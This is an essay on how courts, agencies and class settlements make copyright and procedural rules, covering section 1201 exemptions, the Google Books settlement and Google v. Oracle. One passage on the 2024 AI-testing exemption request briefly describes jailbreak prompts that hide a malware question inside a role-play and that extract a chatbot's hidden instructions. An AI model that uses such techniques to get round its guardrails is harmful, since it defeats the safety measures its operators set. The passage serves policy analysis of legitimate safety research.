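Suppose the award would be $100,000, trial costs $50,000 and settlement costs $10,000. The case then goes to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning is more than 40 percentage points higher than the defendant's. If the plaintiff thinks the chance is 75% and the defendant thinks it is 50%, both gain by settling. If the defendant thinks it is 30%, they go to trial.

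The two sides rarely disagree about who would win when the law is clear, and more often do when the facts are close to the legal standard. Priest and Klein concluded that, if both sides have equal amounts at stake and estimate their chances fairly accurately, plaintiffs will win about half the cases that go to trial, whether the legal rule is strict or lenient. A high or low win rate is therefore weak evidence of how the rule works for everyone else. If one side has more at stake, for example because it fears a precedent, it will settle its weak cases and win more than half of those that remain. This fits Galanter's account of repeat players.

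Later researchers found win rates that differ from one half, and some tried to explain the gap. Schauer relied on a weaker version of the theory, that parties are less likely to litigate when an earlier ruling has made the answer fairly clear. If that ruling was a mistake, lawyers still advise their clients that they would lose, the clients settle or never sue, and courts get few chances to correct the rule. Judges also see mostly borderline cases, and may tinker with a good rule because they never see the 99% of disputes in which it works.

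### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a thousand projects train language models on a disputed kind of text, and 20 of them can afford licences. The owners of the text sue ten of those 20, because there is little point in suing a project that cannot pay.

The judge has to decide whether training without a licence is lawful, and wants to know whether requiring licences would stop useful work. Only 2% of the projects that the ruling would affect could pay for a licence, but all ten defendants could, so the requirement looks bearable. If the judge requires licences, 20 projects will buy them and the other 980 will have to stop, switch to other text or break the law.

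Nobody has lied to the judge, and hearing more cases of the same sort would not help. If the ten defendants had been drawn at random from the thousand, there would be about an 82% chance that none of them could pay, and less than a one in a quintillion chance that all of them could.

The error is harmless if the judge limits the holding to defendants that can readily buy licences. The 980 small projects can then continue until somebody brings a case about them. Some may still stop out of caution, especially if the opinion contains broad remarks about training, but those remarks are dicta and a later court can ignore them.

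The error also does no harm if the judge's reasoning does not depend on ability to pay. For example, a ruling that copyright does not protect this kind of text at all would benefit all 1,000 projects, whatever the defendants' wealth. The error is also harmless if the owners will license small projects for almost nothing.

Sony's interests matched those of other device makers, but some of the ten rich defendants here might prefer a licence requirement that they can afford and their smaller rivals cannot. Those defendants would have no reason to tell the judge about the 2%. The small projects could supply the figure in an amicus brief, but they would have to know about the case and pay a lawyer.

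### What legislators get wrong

Schauer recommended that courts delay making rules until they had seen several cases, decide the early ones narrowly, and leave more rules to agencies and expert committees. He knew that legislators also respond to vivid cases. Megan's Law, which requires authorities to notify communities about sex offenders, followed the murder of a seven-year-old girl. He claimed only that the distortion is probably smaller for legislators, because they do not have to decide a particular case while they write a rule.

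Emily Sherwin (2006) found his warnings very persuasive but thought his verdict on judge-made law might be too severe. In *Judges as Rulemakers* she defended the courts' traditional methods of following precedent and comparing each new case with earlier ones, which make judges think about disputes other than the present one.

Rachlinski, a law professor at Cornell, thought that courts and legislatures make different mistakes. Legislators spend much of their time on budgets, so they are used to weighing one good thing against another, and they can commission research on everyone a law would affect. But they can fit a law too closely to one incident. In the late 1970s chemical waste leaked into homes at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Congress responded with a statute that made past and present landowners, and companies that had dumped waste, pay for cleaning up abandoned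 sites. The statute suited Love Canal, where many families lived on the land and the one company that had done the dumping could afford to pay. At other sites, some companies were bankrupt and the rest had to pay the bankrupt companies' share, or the rules required an expensive clean-up of land where nobody lived.

Courts can do less damage of this kind because they have fewer remedies. They can award money or order a party to do something, but they cannot design a national programme. They also see a problem from several sides. A legislator considering a misleading credit card offer sees customers asking for protection from a business. A court may see that case one month and a business suing a customer who refuses to pay the next. Other courts face the same question, and lawyers can compare the results. Over time judges have sorted a wide variety of product injuries into three types, according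 to whether the maker built the product badly, designed it badly or failed to warn people.

The U.S. Supreme Court benefits least from courts trying different answers, because it has no equal to try another one. Rachlinski's defence of judge-made law is therefore strongest before the justices settle a question, while many courts are still working on it. Even then, courts can learn too slowly for new technologies. They took decades to learn how to sort product injuries, and a company may have built a whole business on the first ruling before a second court rules.

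Contrary to the usual advice, he concluded that legislatures should handle long-standing problems that need careful balancing, such as tobacco, and that courts may be better at dealing with sudden disasters. He acknowledged that political pressure on legislators complicates this, and his analysis was mainly about how people think.

Neil Komesar, a law professor at Wisconsin, centred the comparison on political pressure. In *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994) he objected to the common argument that because courts do a job badly, a legislature or the market should do it. That follows only if the alternative would do better. To find out, he asked how much each person has at stake, and how much effort and money that person needs to understand the issue and take part.

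One of his examples was *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Company*, a suit by neighbours of a cement plant near Albany, New York, over its dirt, smoke and vibration. In 1970 New York's highest court let the plant stay open if it paid the neighbours for their permanent losses, and said that a private lawsuit was no place to solve air pollution. But people who lived further away and suffered a little from the dust had losses too small to justify hiring a lawyer or bargaining with the company, and too small to make most of them lobby a legislator. Courts, markets and legislatures all tend to work badly when many people each have a little at stake and the facts are complicated.

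In Komesar's account, judges with secure jobs are harder to lobby than legislators, so courts may be the better choice when a small, well-organised group dominates the legislature. But lawsuits are expensive and there are few judges, so courts cannot take on every problem that politicians handle badly.

The 980 small projects in the invented example would probably struggle in Congress as well. They might do better in an agency's notice-and-comment procedure, even against experienced industry groups.

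### Notice and comment for judges

In *Notice-and-Comment Judicial Decisionmaking* (2009), Michael Abramowicz and Thomas Colby, both at George Washington University, proposed bringing that procedure into the courts. They pointed out that usually no one, including the parties, can comment on a judge's draft opinion before it becomes final, so opinions contain errors and have far-reaching consequences that the judges did not foresee. Under their proposal, judges would invite public comments on a draft before making it final. Abramowicz and Colby tested the idea by putting their own article out for public comment, and they thanked seven people for suggestions they had adopted.

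Outsiders commenting on a draft opinion could object to a particular sentence, whereas the writer of an amicus brief has to guess what the judges will say. In the invented example, a small project could read the draft, see that the judge assumed everyone could buy a licence, and explain that 98% could not. The judge could then narrow the holding before anybody relied on it.

The most obvious objection to publishing drafts for comment is the extra work for judges, who have small staffs and could receive thousands of comments in a case about a popular technology. According to Schauer, the Supreme Court decided only 83 of the 7,781 cases presented to it in its 2003 term by full opinion after argument, so the procedure might be manageable there. The appeals courts decide far more cases and would have to limit it to opinions that make new rules, which judges would have to recognise as such.

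Delay would hurt the parties, who have usually waited years for a decision. A court could announce who had won and hold back only its reasons. But if the comments then showed that the reasoning was wrong, the judges would have to either reverse the announced result or defend reasoning they no longer believed.

Judicial independence is harder to protect. Companies, politicians and campaigners could attack a published draft, and a judge who changed it after thousands of angry messages might seem to have given in even if the change was right. Repeat players would have the best lawyers to write comments, as they already do for briefs. Defenders of the idea can answer that federal judges have life tenure and already receive briefs from the same groups. They would still have to decide whether judges must answer the comments. Agencies take comments seriously partly because a court can strike down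 a rule if the agency ignored an important comment, but no higher court could overturn a Supreme Court decision for that reason.

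## Researchers before the US Copyright Office, 1998–2026

Computer scientists who study other people's software have asked both a court and an agency for legal protection, so the two routes can be compared fairly directly. In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a consortium of record and electronics companies, challenged the public to remove the inaudible watermarks it planned to put in music files. Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and his colleagues reported that they had defeated all four watermarks. Claiming the prize money required signing a confidentiality agreement, so they gave it up and wrote a paper for a conference in April 2001.

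Before the conference, a lawyer at the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade group, warned Felten in a letter that publishing the paper could expose his team to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The team withdrew the paper. In June it sued the RIAA and others, asking a federal court in New Jersey to declare that publication was lawful. The RIAA then said that it never intended to sue, and the team presented the paper at another conference in August. In November the judge dismissed *Felten v. RIAA* because he saw no dispute left to decide. The letter had delayed the paper by about four months, and researchers who might receive similar letters still did not know whether the RIAA had been right about the law.

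### Digital locks and the three-year review

The RIAA was relying on section 1201 of the Act, which generally forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. A law firm's guide, *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026), explains that this can apply even when the eventual use of the work is lawful. A critic who decrypts a film to quote ten seconds of it in a review may break section 1201 without infringing copyright. Congress wrote in permanent exceptions for encryption research, if the researcher asks for permission, and for security testing, if the computer's owner gives permission.

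Congress expected the ban to block some lawful uses, so it told the Librarian of Congress to consider temporary exemptions every three years. The Copyright Office, which is part of the Library, runs the proceeding. It invites petitions, groups them into classes, and takes supporting comments, then opposing comments, then reply comments. It holds hearings and may send participants further questions. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, and sends a recommendation to the Librarian, who issues the rule.

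Supporters of an exemption have to show that the ban is more likely than not to harm lawful uses, under the standard that the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) set out in its latest final rule. An exemption protects the person who breaks a lock, but the Librarian cannot legalise the sale of tools for breaking it.

The first Section 1201 rulemaking, in 2000, produced two exemptions. In the ninth, which ended in October 2024, the Register recommended more than two dozen. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Office received about 50 written submissions after its notice of proposed rules. Forty-one people from 19 groups spoke at three days of online hearings, and four more spoke in an audience session.

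People who do not take part can lose out here too. The previous round produced an exemption that let players with physical disabilities bypass locks on video games to use other controllers. Nobody petitioned to renew it in 2023, so it lapsed. The Register recommended every renewal that somebody requested, so filing a short form would probably have saved it.

### What security researchers and text miners obtained

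Felten did much better before the agency than he had in court. In 2006 he and his student Alex Halderman won a narrow exemption after copy-protection software on some Sony BMG music CDs opened security holes in customers' computers. In 2015 they and other academics, including Steven Bellovin and Matt Blaze, won a broader one for good-faith security research on consumer devices, voting machines, cars and some medical devices. The Librarian of Congress delayed most of it for a year to let other agencies prepare. In 2018 the Librarian dropped the list of devices, so researchers could study almost any computer program on a device they had lawfully acquired or whose owner had given permission. In 2021 the Librarian removed the condition that the research not violate any other law.

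Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who had also sought the 2015 exemption, sued the government with an engineer in 2016, arguing that section 1201 violated freedom of speech. In August 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected their broadest challenge. The Librarian widened the exemption twice during those eight years. Still, security researchers had waited 17 years after the Act for general protection, and they have to ask for it again every three years.

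In 2021, researchers at nonprofit universities gained an exemption that let them break the digital locks on e-books and films for text and data mining (searching thousands of works for patterns). Authors Alliance, a group of authors who favour wide access to their work, had asked for it with university teachers and libraries. Publishers and film companies had opposed it. The 2024 rule let researchers at other nonprofit universities use an existing collection for their own projects. The universities must secure the collections with either measures agreed with the copyright owners or those they use for their own highly confidential information.

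### The request to test AI systems

Testing a chatbot for bias often means trying to make it misbehave, and the company that runs it may treat this as a breach of its terms. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, which connects businesses with security testers, joined OpenPolicy and the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, in asking for a wider exemption that would also cover research into other harmful output, such as synthetic sexual images and copied work. A group of academic researchers supported them and proposed the term "trustworthiness" research. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such work. Weiss filed no opening comment and did not speak at the hearing, so organised groups and academics argued for the exemption.

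The opponents were the app developers' trade association ACT, a group of copyright owners called Joint Creators II, and the two bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. The licensing bodies feared that the exemption would cover disc players and televisions with AI built in. Opponents also argued that the request was too vague and that legislators should make new law on AI. None of the companies behind the major chatbots opposed the petition in its own name, although their terms of service turned out to be the central issue.

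Shira Perlmutter, the Register, agreed that the research was valuable and probably noninfringing. But she recommended refusal because, on the evidence before her, section 1201 was not what stood in its way. Her reasoning depended on what researchers actually do:

- **New accounts.** After a ban, a researcher may open another account. Most district courts have held that using a valid password, even without permission, does not amount to breaking a lock.
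- **Limits on use.** Companies cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. Researchers usually cope by waiting longer between requests, which keeps them within the cap.
- **Guardrails.** Filters and training make a chatbot refuse harmful requests. A researcher may get round them with a "jailbreak" prompt, for instance by hiding a question about malicious software inside a role-play. The system processes that prompt like any other, so in Perlmutter's view the researcher has not disabled anything.

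She also found little evidence that fear of section 1201 had stopped anyone. Midjourney, an image-generating service, twice banned an author who was investigating whether it copied existing works, but he opened two more accounts and finished the project. In another study, researchers could not fully test Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because their accounts were suspended, but they did not say the law had deterred them. She thought an unnecessary exemption might even do harm by implying that researchers outside its terms were breaking the law.

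NTIA supported an exemption. It agreed with Perlmutter about new accounts and limits on use, but thought that using a jailbreak prompt to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions would bypass a technical measure. It also accepted academics' statements that the law discouraged them. Perlmutter answered that the academics had not named any project that anyone had dropped because of section 1201.

Both positions have merit. People who abandon a study for fear of a lawsuit rarely say so publicly, so concrete examples are hard to collect. But the burden of proof would mean little if general statements of fear could satisfy it.

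The refusal still helped the supporters. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, co-written by Harley Geiger, who had spoken for the Hacking Policy Council at the hearing, noted that researchers threatened under section 1201 could now point to the Register's reasoning. However, courts do not have to follow that reasoning, and it does not protect researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute, or stop companies from closing their accounts.

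An exemption would not have stopped that either, because the Librarian can lift the ban on breaking digital locks but cannot rewrite a company's contract with its users. The researchers had a full hearing, but the agency lacked the power to solve their main problem, and Perlmutter suggested that Congress might wish to act. Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, likewise said that the refusal was not a judgment on the policy behind the research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

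Petitions for the tenth round, now under way, were due on 24 August 2026, and anyone who missed that date will normally have to wait three years for another chance. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Office received 43 renewal petitions. On 28 October it announced that the Register intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew enough opposition that its supporters must make their case again.

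Blaze and Bellovin asked the Office to renew the security research exemption, and the Association of Research Libraries (ARL 2026) welcomed the plan to renew the text-mining exemption. The Office sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions, and the disputed renewal, into ten classes. Supporters' first comments are due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. The new exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

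### Ten thousand comments on AI

The three-year review could not settle whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work. In August 2023 the Copyright Office opened a separate inquiry by publishing a list of questions, without proposing a rule. It received more than 10,000 comments from artists, publishers, technology companies, sports leagues and a class of middle-school pupils, among others. A British government consultation on the same subject later drew about 11,500 responses.

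The Office published its answers in parts, and on 9 May 2025 it released a "pre-publication version" of the part on training. According to a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026), the Office thought that assembling training data and training a model generally involve copying that needs either permission or a defence such as fair use. It said that whether the defence succeeds depends on the facts, and that the defence is good for a model used in research or analysis but weaker for a commercial model whose output competes with the works it was trained on.

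The Office gave particular weight to market harm, including lost sales, lost licence fees and market dilution, even where no AI output closely resembles an author's own work. It did not call for an immediate compulsory licence like the one Congress gave piano-roll makers in 1909. It regarded such licences as a serious limit on owners' rights, suitable only where the market had clearly failed.

These conclusions do not bind courts or AI companies. More than 10,000 comments went into the document, compared with about 50 submissions for the rule that has legal force until October 2027. Because the Office was not making a rule, it had no duty to answer significant comments.

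The Copyright Office's draft report on AI training is not binding, but it can still persuade a judge. The authors suing Meta in *Kadrey* filed a copy and urged the court to defer to it, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) noted in *U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use*, published on Techdirt. The EFF, a digital-rights group that had represented Felten in 2001, argued that the Office had confused training a model with what people later do with it, and that no court had ever endorsed the theory of market dilution.

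Less than seven weeks after the release, Judges Chhabria and Alsup disagreed about market dilution. The Office therefore persuaded at most Chhabria, who may well have reached the same conclusion on his own. The Justice Department has since taken a view of AI training contrary to the Office's in the New York case against OpenAI.

### Whose comments change rules

A large number of comments does not show that everyone had an equal say. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules that US labour and transport agencies made between 1994 and 2001. Businesses and their associations sent about 57% of the comments, and public interest groups about 6%. The researchers recorded whether each commenter wanted more or less regulation than the agency had proposed, then compared each proposed rule with the final one to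 see which way it had moved.

Agencies tended to change rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but did not appear to do so for other groups. The pattern was stronger when businesses submitted a larger share of the comments on a rule. These findings are better evidence of influence than a count of participants, because they concern changes to the rules.

It does not quite prove that the comments caused the changes. Businesses may have sent better information, or asked for things the agency was already inclined to do. Most of the rules were also obscure, with about 50 comments on average, and businesses had to comply with many of them. Marissa Martino Golden (1998), in *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process*, had looked at fewer rules and found that businesses dominated the comments at the environmental and road-safety agencies, but she did not find that they had undue influence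 on the outcome.

Copyright disputes fit this research awkwardly because large businesses are on both sides. Film studios and publishers commented on AI training, and so did the companies that train models. Companies and trade groups also appeared both for and against the 2024 request over AI testing. The evidence is more worrying for people whose interests no business shares, such as the players who lost their exemption. But individuals have done well in the three-year review when they were persistent and expert, as Felten was, and filing a petition costs much less than bringing a suit.

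### The suit over the Register

On 8 May 2025 President Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden. On 10 May, the day after the Office released its analysis of AI training, the White House emailed Perlmutter to dismiss her too. Trump named Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian. Perlmutter sued, claiming her removal was unlawful. Judge Timothy Kelly refused to reinstate her while the case continued, but an appeals court reversed that decision 2–1, according to SCOTUSblog.

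The government took the dispute to the Supreme Court in October 2025. On 30 June 2026 the justices let Perlmutter stay in office for now, in an unsigned order that was "not a ruling on the merits", according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026). The analysis of AI training was then still a pre-publication version, more than a year after its release. In early July Kelly ordered both sides to file further arguments.

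The parties dispute who may dismiss one official, but the outcome could affect everyone who relies on an exemption. The law scholar Reid (2026) explains why in *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter*. The Library formally belongs to the legislative branch, but in a separate case about the Federal Trade Commission, decided that same summer, the justices treated making rules as an executive function and gave the president wide power to dismiss the officials who perform such functions. If courts apply that reasoning to the Register, they could either strip the Copyright Office of its executive work, which could end the three-year review, or let the president control the Register.

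Security researchers, repairers and blind readers who need to unlock e-books depend on the review, but none of them is a party to Perlmutter's suit. Reid thinks the administration may never reach the constitutional question, because no statute stops the president from choosing a new Librarian.

Congress may change the arrangement first. In June 2026 the House passed a bill to take the Copyright Office out of the Librarian's supervision and make the Register a presidential appointee, subject to Senate confirmation. Writing for the EFF, Mullin (2026) objected in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul* that this would make the Office more political. The House passed the bill by voice vote, so there is no record of how each member voted. If the Senate does not pass it, a newly confirmed Librarian could lawfully replace Perlmutter and would also decide which exemptions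 to adopt in October 2027.

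## The Google Books settlement, 2005–2015

Two years of confidential talks in the lawsuit over Google's scanning of library books produced a settlement that would have governed the online sale of millions of out-of-print books. The Copyright Office publishes each proposed exemption and takes comments before anyone decides, but the parties to a lawsuit can privately negotiate terms that affect just as many people.

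### Scanning without permission

In 2004 Google announced that it would copy books from several major research libraries. According to the law professor James Grimmelmann's *The Elephantine Google Books Settlement* (2011), Google's employees photographed every page and its computers recognised the words, so that people could search the books much as they searched the web. Anyone could download a book whose copyright had expired. For a book still in copyright, Google showed only "snippets", short passages around the search term, unless the owner let it show more. Google turned off the snippets if an owner objected, but it did not ask permission before scanning.

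The libraries were taking a legal risk too. Samuelson's *The Google Book Settlement As Copyright Reform* explains that constitutional law reduced this risk for state universities, because courts had held that they did not have to pay damages for infringing copyright. The University of Michigan offered Google nearly eight million books, including many in copyright, while Harvard and Stanford generally supplied only books whose copyright had expired.

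In September 2005 the Authors Guild and three authors sued Google on behalf of everyone who owned the copyright in a book in the University of Michigan's library. Five large publishers brought their own suit a month later. Google's main defence was fair use. Many observers expected a ruling on whether a company could copy whole books to build a search tool, but the parties began settlement talks in 2006 and announced an agreement on 28 October 2008.

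### What Google would have received

The settlement's terms for past scanning were fairly simple. Google would pay at least $45 million in total, and at least $60 for each book that an owner claimed.

The rest of the settlement was a business plan. Google could sell online access to single books, sell libraries a subscription to the whole collection, and show up to 20% of a book's pages for free beside advertisements. It would keep 37% of the income, and the other 63% would go to the Book Rights Registry, a new body run jointly by authors and publishers. The Registry would pay the owners who had claimed their books and hold the money owed to those who had not.

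Google needed the owner's permission before showing or selling any part of a book in print, but it could sell an out-of-print book until the owner told it to stop. Many owners of out-of-print books were hard to find. An author might have died and left the copyright to children who did not know they had it, or a publisher might have closed. Lawyers call a book an orphan work if nobody can find its owner after a careful search. By the deadline for leaving the settlement, owners had claimed only about a million of the roughly 12 million books Google had scanned, though some of the others were out of copyright.

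Congress had considered orphan works bills in 2006 and 2008 but passed neither. The bills followed a Copyright Office proposal to let anyone use an orphan work after a reasonably diligent search. The settlement would have let only Google use orphan works, and would not have required a search.

### Rule 23 and the silent owners

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a class action only if the class is too large for everyone to join, the representatives' claims raise questions common to the class and are typical of it, and the representatives will adequately protect the other members' interests. Most members never appear in court, so they must receive notice of the terms when their representatives want to settle. They can opt out and keep their right to sue, or stay in and object. The judge then holds a fairness hearing and may approve the settlement only if it is "fair, reasonable,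 and adequate".

In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected a settlement that would have set up a compensation scheme for people exposed to asbestos. Those who were already ill wanted large payments soon, while those who might fall ill later needed the fund to last. Many in the second group could not sensibly decide whether to opt out because they did not know whether they would ever fall ill. The justices acknowledged a sensible argument for a national scheme, but Congress had not adopted one.

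An ordinary contract with the Authors Guild would have covered only authors who agreed to it, and the Guild had about 8,500 members. By Samuelson's rough estimate, the settlement class may have had tens of millions. Class members who did nothing would have licensed Google to sell their out-of-print books. They could have withdrawn a book later, but they would have given up any claim over what Google had already done with it.

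Formally, Google's licence was not exclusive, since owners could sell the same rights to anyone. But a rival bookseller could not buy rights from an owner nobody could find. It would have had to scan the books without permission, wait to be sued and hope to settle on the same terms. Grimmelmann thought the Guild and the publishers would have had good reason to resist such a settlement. So the Google settlement would have set the terms on which companies outside the case could sell old books.

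The settlement did not cover pictures, but a coalition led by the American Society of Media Photographers objected both that it left photographers out and that its terms were unfair. Grimmelmann thought both complaints made sense, because the terms for books would in practice have fixed what photographers could get in a later deal of their own.

Samuelson, a Berkeley law professor who wrote to the judge for a group of academic authors, argued that the settlement resembled a statute. Besides the licence, it would have resolved a long dispute between authors and publishers over who owned electronic rights, and protected Google if it wrongly judged a book to be out of copyright. Congress might have done any of these things, but hardly for one company. She traced the idea that the settlement could serve as reform to Dan Clancy, the engineering director of Google's project. When he asked for her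 support, he argued that only the settlement could open up these books, because Congress was too dysfunctional on copyright.

### The objectors

The parties sent out more than 1.26 million notices in 36 languages. The heirs of John Steinbeck and other authors won a four-month delay so people could study the terms. Hundreds of letters and briefs arrived in late summer 2009. Grimmelmann's students sorted the complaints about the first version of the settlement into 76 issues, according to Laboratorium's *New White Paper on Settlement Objections* (2009).

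Academic authors said the Guild did not speak for them. Scholars had written many of the books in research libraries, and they usually cared more about readers than about royalties. Many wanted orphan books to be free, and many thought Google's scanning was fair use, so they would never have sued.

France and Germany objected that an American court was about to license the work of their citizens. Amazon and Microsoft argued that the settlement would break copyright law and give Google a monopoly. Privacy groups pointed out that Google could record which pages each person read and for how long.

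The settlement also had supporters, many with no copyright at stake. According to ARL (2009), most of the filers who owned no rights in the books were research institutions and non-profit groups, and some backed the settlement for their users' sake. The National Federation of the Blind wrote that it would give the estimated thirty million Americans who could not read print unprecedented access. The main library associations generally approved of it but worried about prices and access, as American Libraries' *Library Groups Advise Justice Department on Google Books Settlement* reported.

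The most influential filing was the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2009). The department praised the aim of bringing old books back into use, but said that disposing of the rights to millions of works was normally a job for legislation. It was concerned that the class representatives could not speak for owners with such different interests. The largest publishers, for instance, expected to negotiate their own deals with Google, so the terms they had helped write would mostly bind other people. The department did not argue that a class could never license future conduct. An appeals court had once approved a settlement in which landowners gave a company continuing rights to use land along railway lines.

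The parties withdrew the settlement and filed a revised version in November 2009. It covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office or published in Britain, Canada or Australia. It added a fiduciary to look after unclaimed books and no longer let the Registry approve new uses that nobody had yet described. It also dropped a rule that would have given the money earned by unclaimed books to authors and publishers who had registered, leaving them little reason to look for the missing owners.

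These were real concessions to people outside the negotiations. But Google would still have been the only company able to sell the unclaimed books without risking copyright liability. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2010) called the new version "a bridge too far".

### Judge Chin's refusal

Judge Denny Chin held the fairness hearing on 18 February 2010 and heard 26 objectors and amici in about six hours. In his ruling thirteen months later, *The Authors Guild et al v. Google Inc* (2011), he counted about 500 submissions on the two versions of the settlement, the great majority of them hostile, and some 6,800 class members who had opted out. The authors' lawyers replied that these were small numbers for a class of hundreds of thousands or millions. Chin thought the number of opt-outs was extremely high.

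Judge Chin rejected some of the objections. He found the notice adequate, and thought the privacy worries were real but not enough to defeat the settlement. Most of the factors that judges in his circuit normally consider favoured approval, because a trial would have been slow and costly and the authors might have lost.

Judge Chin's main objection was that the settlement went far beyond the lawsuit. The authors had sued over scanning and snippets, but the settlement would also have let Google sell whole books without permission, which it had never done. Google's lawyer admitted at the hearing that the company would not have tried to defend such sales, so Google would have gained more from settling than from winning the case. Chin held that Rule 23 did not allow him to approve the settlement. The government thought a settlement limited to past scanning would have been appropriate. The authors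 who settled with the AI company Anthropic in 2025 released only claims about past conduct.

Chin also found that the representatives had not adequately protected some class members, including academic authors and the owners of unclaimed books. The parties answered that many people ignore the notice in any class action and are still bound. He replied that those people normally give up a claim for money over past conduct, whereas here class members who stayed silent would be licensing future sales of their work. He quoted a letter from a Texas author whose grandfather had published his own memoir, *Dust and Snow*, in 1988 and had since died. Google would probably have failed to trace the publisher and treated the book as an orphan, though the family knew who owned it.

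Finally, Chin thought that Congress, rather than "private, self-interested parties", should decide who looked after unclaimed books and on what terms. He cited the Supreme Court's deference to Congress in the Sony case and gave the objections of foreign governments as another reason to leave the matter to legislators. He also mentioned that the bills of 2006 and 2008 had failed.

Grimmelmann shared much of the unease but found Chin's legal reasoning thin. Chin never explained why the railway settlement was different and left open whether the terms would have broken copyright law. The Copyright Act doesn't mention orphan works, so respect for Congress was a reason for caution, not a rule that the settlement broke. Grimmelmann thought the best argument against the deal was that it combined several problems, using a class action to bind untraceable owners to future uses of their books by a single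 company.

Chin invited the parties to try again with an opt-in settlement, covering only owners who agreed to take part. That would have met most of the objections, but it would also have removed the main public benefit, access to unclaimed books, because owners who could not be found could not opt in.

### Fair use after all

The authors went back to court. Chin certified a class in May 2012, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court covering New York, vacated that order and told him to consider fair use first, according to the law firm ARE Law. In November 2013 he ruled for Google, which by then had scanned more than 20 million books. Techdirt's *Google Gets Total Victory Over Authors Guild* quotes his opinion that the project brought "significant public benefits" without harming copyright owners.

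The Second Circuit agreed in October 2015. The judges held that Google had copied the books to provide information about them, and that snippets were too short and scattered to replace a purchase, even if the search tool cost authors some sales. Google could also give the libraries digital copies of the books they had supplied, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Authors Guild, Inc. v. Google Inc* (2015). The Authors Guild asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, arguing that the judges had let transformative use override the four factors in the statute, but the Court declined in April 2016.

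The authors did much worse than they would have under the settlement, since Google owed them nothing for lawful scanning. Other companies did better, because the settlement would have protected only Google and its partners, while any company can rely on a precedent. A rival could now build a similar search tool in New York with some confidence. Readers could search the books but still could not read the ones in copyright, because the ruling covered only searching and short extracts.

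### Was the refusal a success?

On one reading, this is how the hearing should work. Fiss had warned that judges get little help with a class settlement because both sides want it approved. The class's lawyers stood to receive $45.5 million if Chin approved this one, so they were unlikely to point out its faults. But Chin got a great deal of help, much of it from people who were not parties, and he used their arguments and sometimes their words.

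But few settlements attract so much scrutiny, and a smaller one might have bound thousands of silent owners without anyone noticing. Opponents of the Google settlement included two of the company's richest competitors and two foreign governments. LLRX's *A Guide For the Perplexed Part IV* notes that the opinion largely follows the Justice Department's objections, and the department's antitrust lawyers had investigated whether the agreement broke competition law.

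The hearing also protected owners better than readers. Rule 23 required Chin to decide whether the settlement was fair to the class, which did not include people who wanted to read the books. He listed what libraries, researchers and disabled people would gain, but those gains could not outweigh unfairness to the owners. Chin could not rewrite the settlement, only approve or reject it. The Justice Department had suggested extending the licence to Google's competitors, but the parties had declined.

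Readers lost a lot when the court refused the settlement. According to a brief from disability groups, only about 5% of published works were available in a form that people who cannot read print could use. Some of these people gained access in 2014, when the Second Circuit held in a related case that libraries could give them the full text of scanned books. Other readers got no such access. Samuelson had hoped that refusing the settlement would revive interest in an orphan works law, and *Legislative Alternatives to the Google Book Settlement* (2011) discussed what Congress might do. Congress has passed no such law for books. A year after the ruling, in *Reforming Copyright Is Possible*, Samuelson (2012) wrote that the settlement's ambition had been "its undoing".

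Whether the refusal was worth that loss depends on what would otherwise have happened. One seller of orphan books is better for readers than none, but Grimmelmann suggested that it might be worse than having either none or many, because one company would control the supply, the prices and the records of who read what. Marybeth Peters, then the Register of Copyrights, had also told Congress that the settlement would interfere with its work on orphan books, and the people running the new system would have had a financial interest in keeping it. That objection is much stronger if Congress was going to pass a statute. Chin could not know in 2011 whether it would, but he knew that two bills had already failed, and his opinion gave no reason to expect that a third would pass.

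## Google v. Oracle and the influence of amicus briefs, 2010–2021

People who objected to the Google Books settlement got a hearing because Rule 23 requires one before a settlement can bind a class. A suit between two companies usually has no such hearing, so outsiders speak mainly through amicus briefs. While the book case went on, Google was also defending Oracle's suit over the software in Android phones. That suit lasted more than ten years, and its central question was whether a company could own commands that millions of programmers had learned to type.

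### What a programming interface does

The makers of a programming language usually supply a library of ready-made code for common tasks, such as sorting a list. An application programming interface, or API, is the set of names and rules programmers use to call on that library.

In the Java language, a programmer who wants the larger of 4 and 6 can type `Math.max(4, 6)`, and the computer returns 6. A line of "declaring code" names this task and places it in a group of related tasks called Math. Through that line, the command reaches the "implementing code", the instructions that compare the numbers. In *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.* (2021), Justice Stephen Breyer compared declaring code to a car's accelerator pedal, a simple control that sets off complicated machinery, and the grouping of tasks to the Dewey Decimal System.

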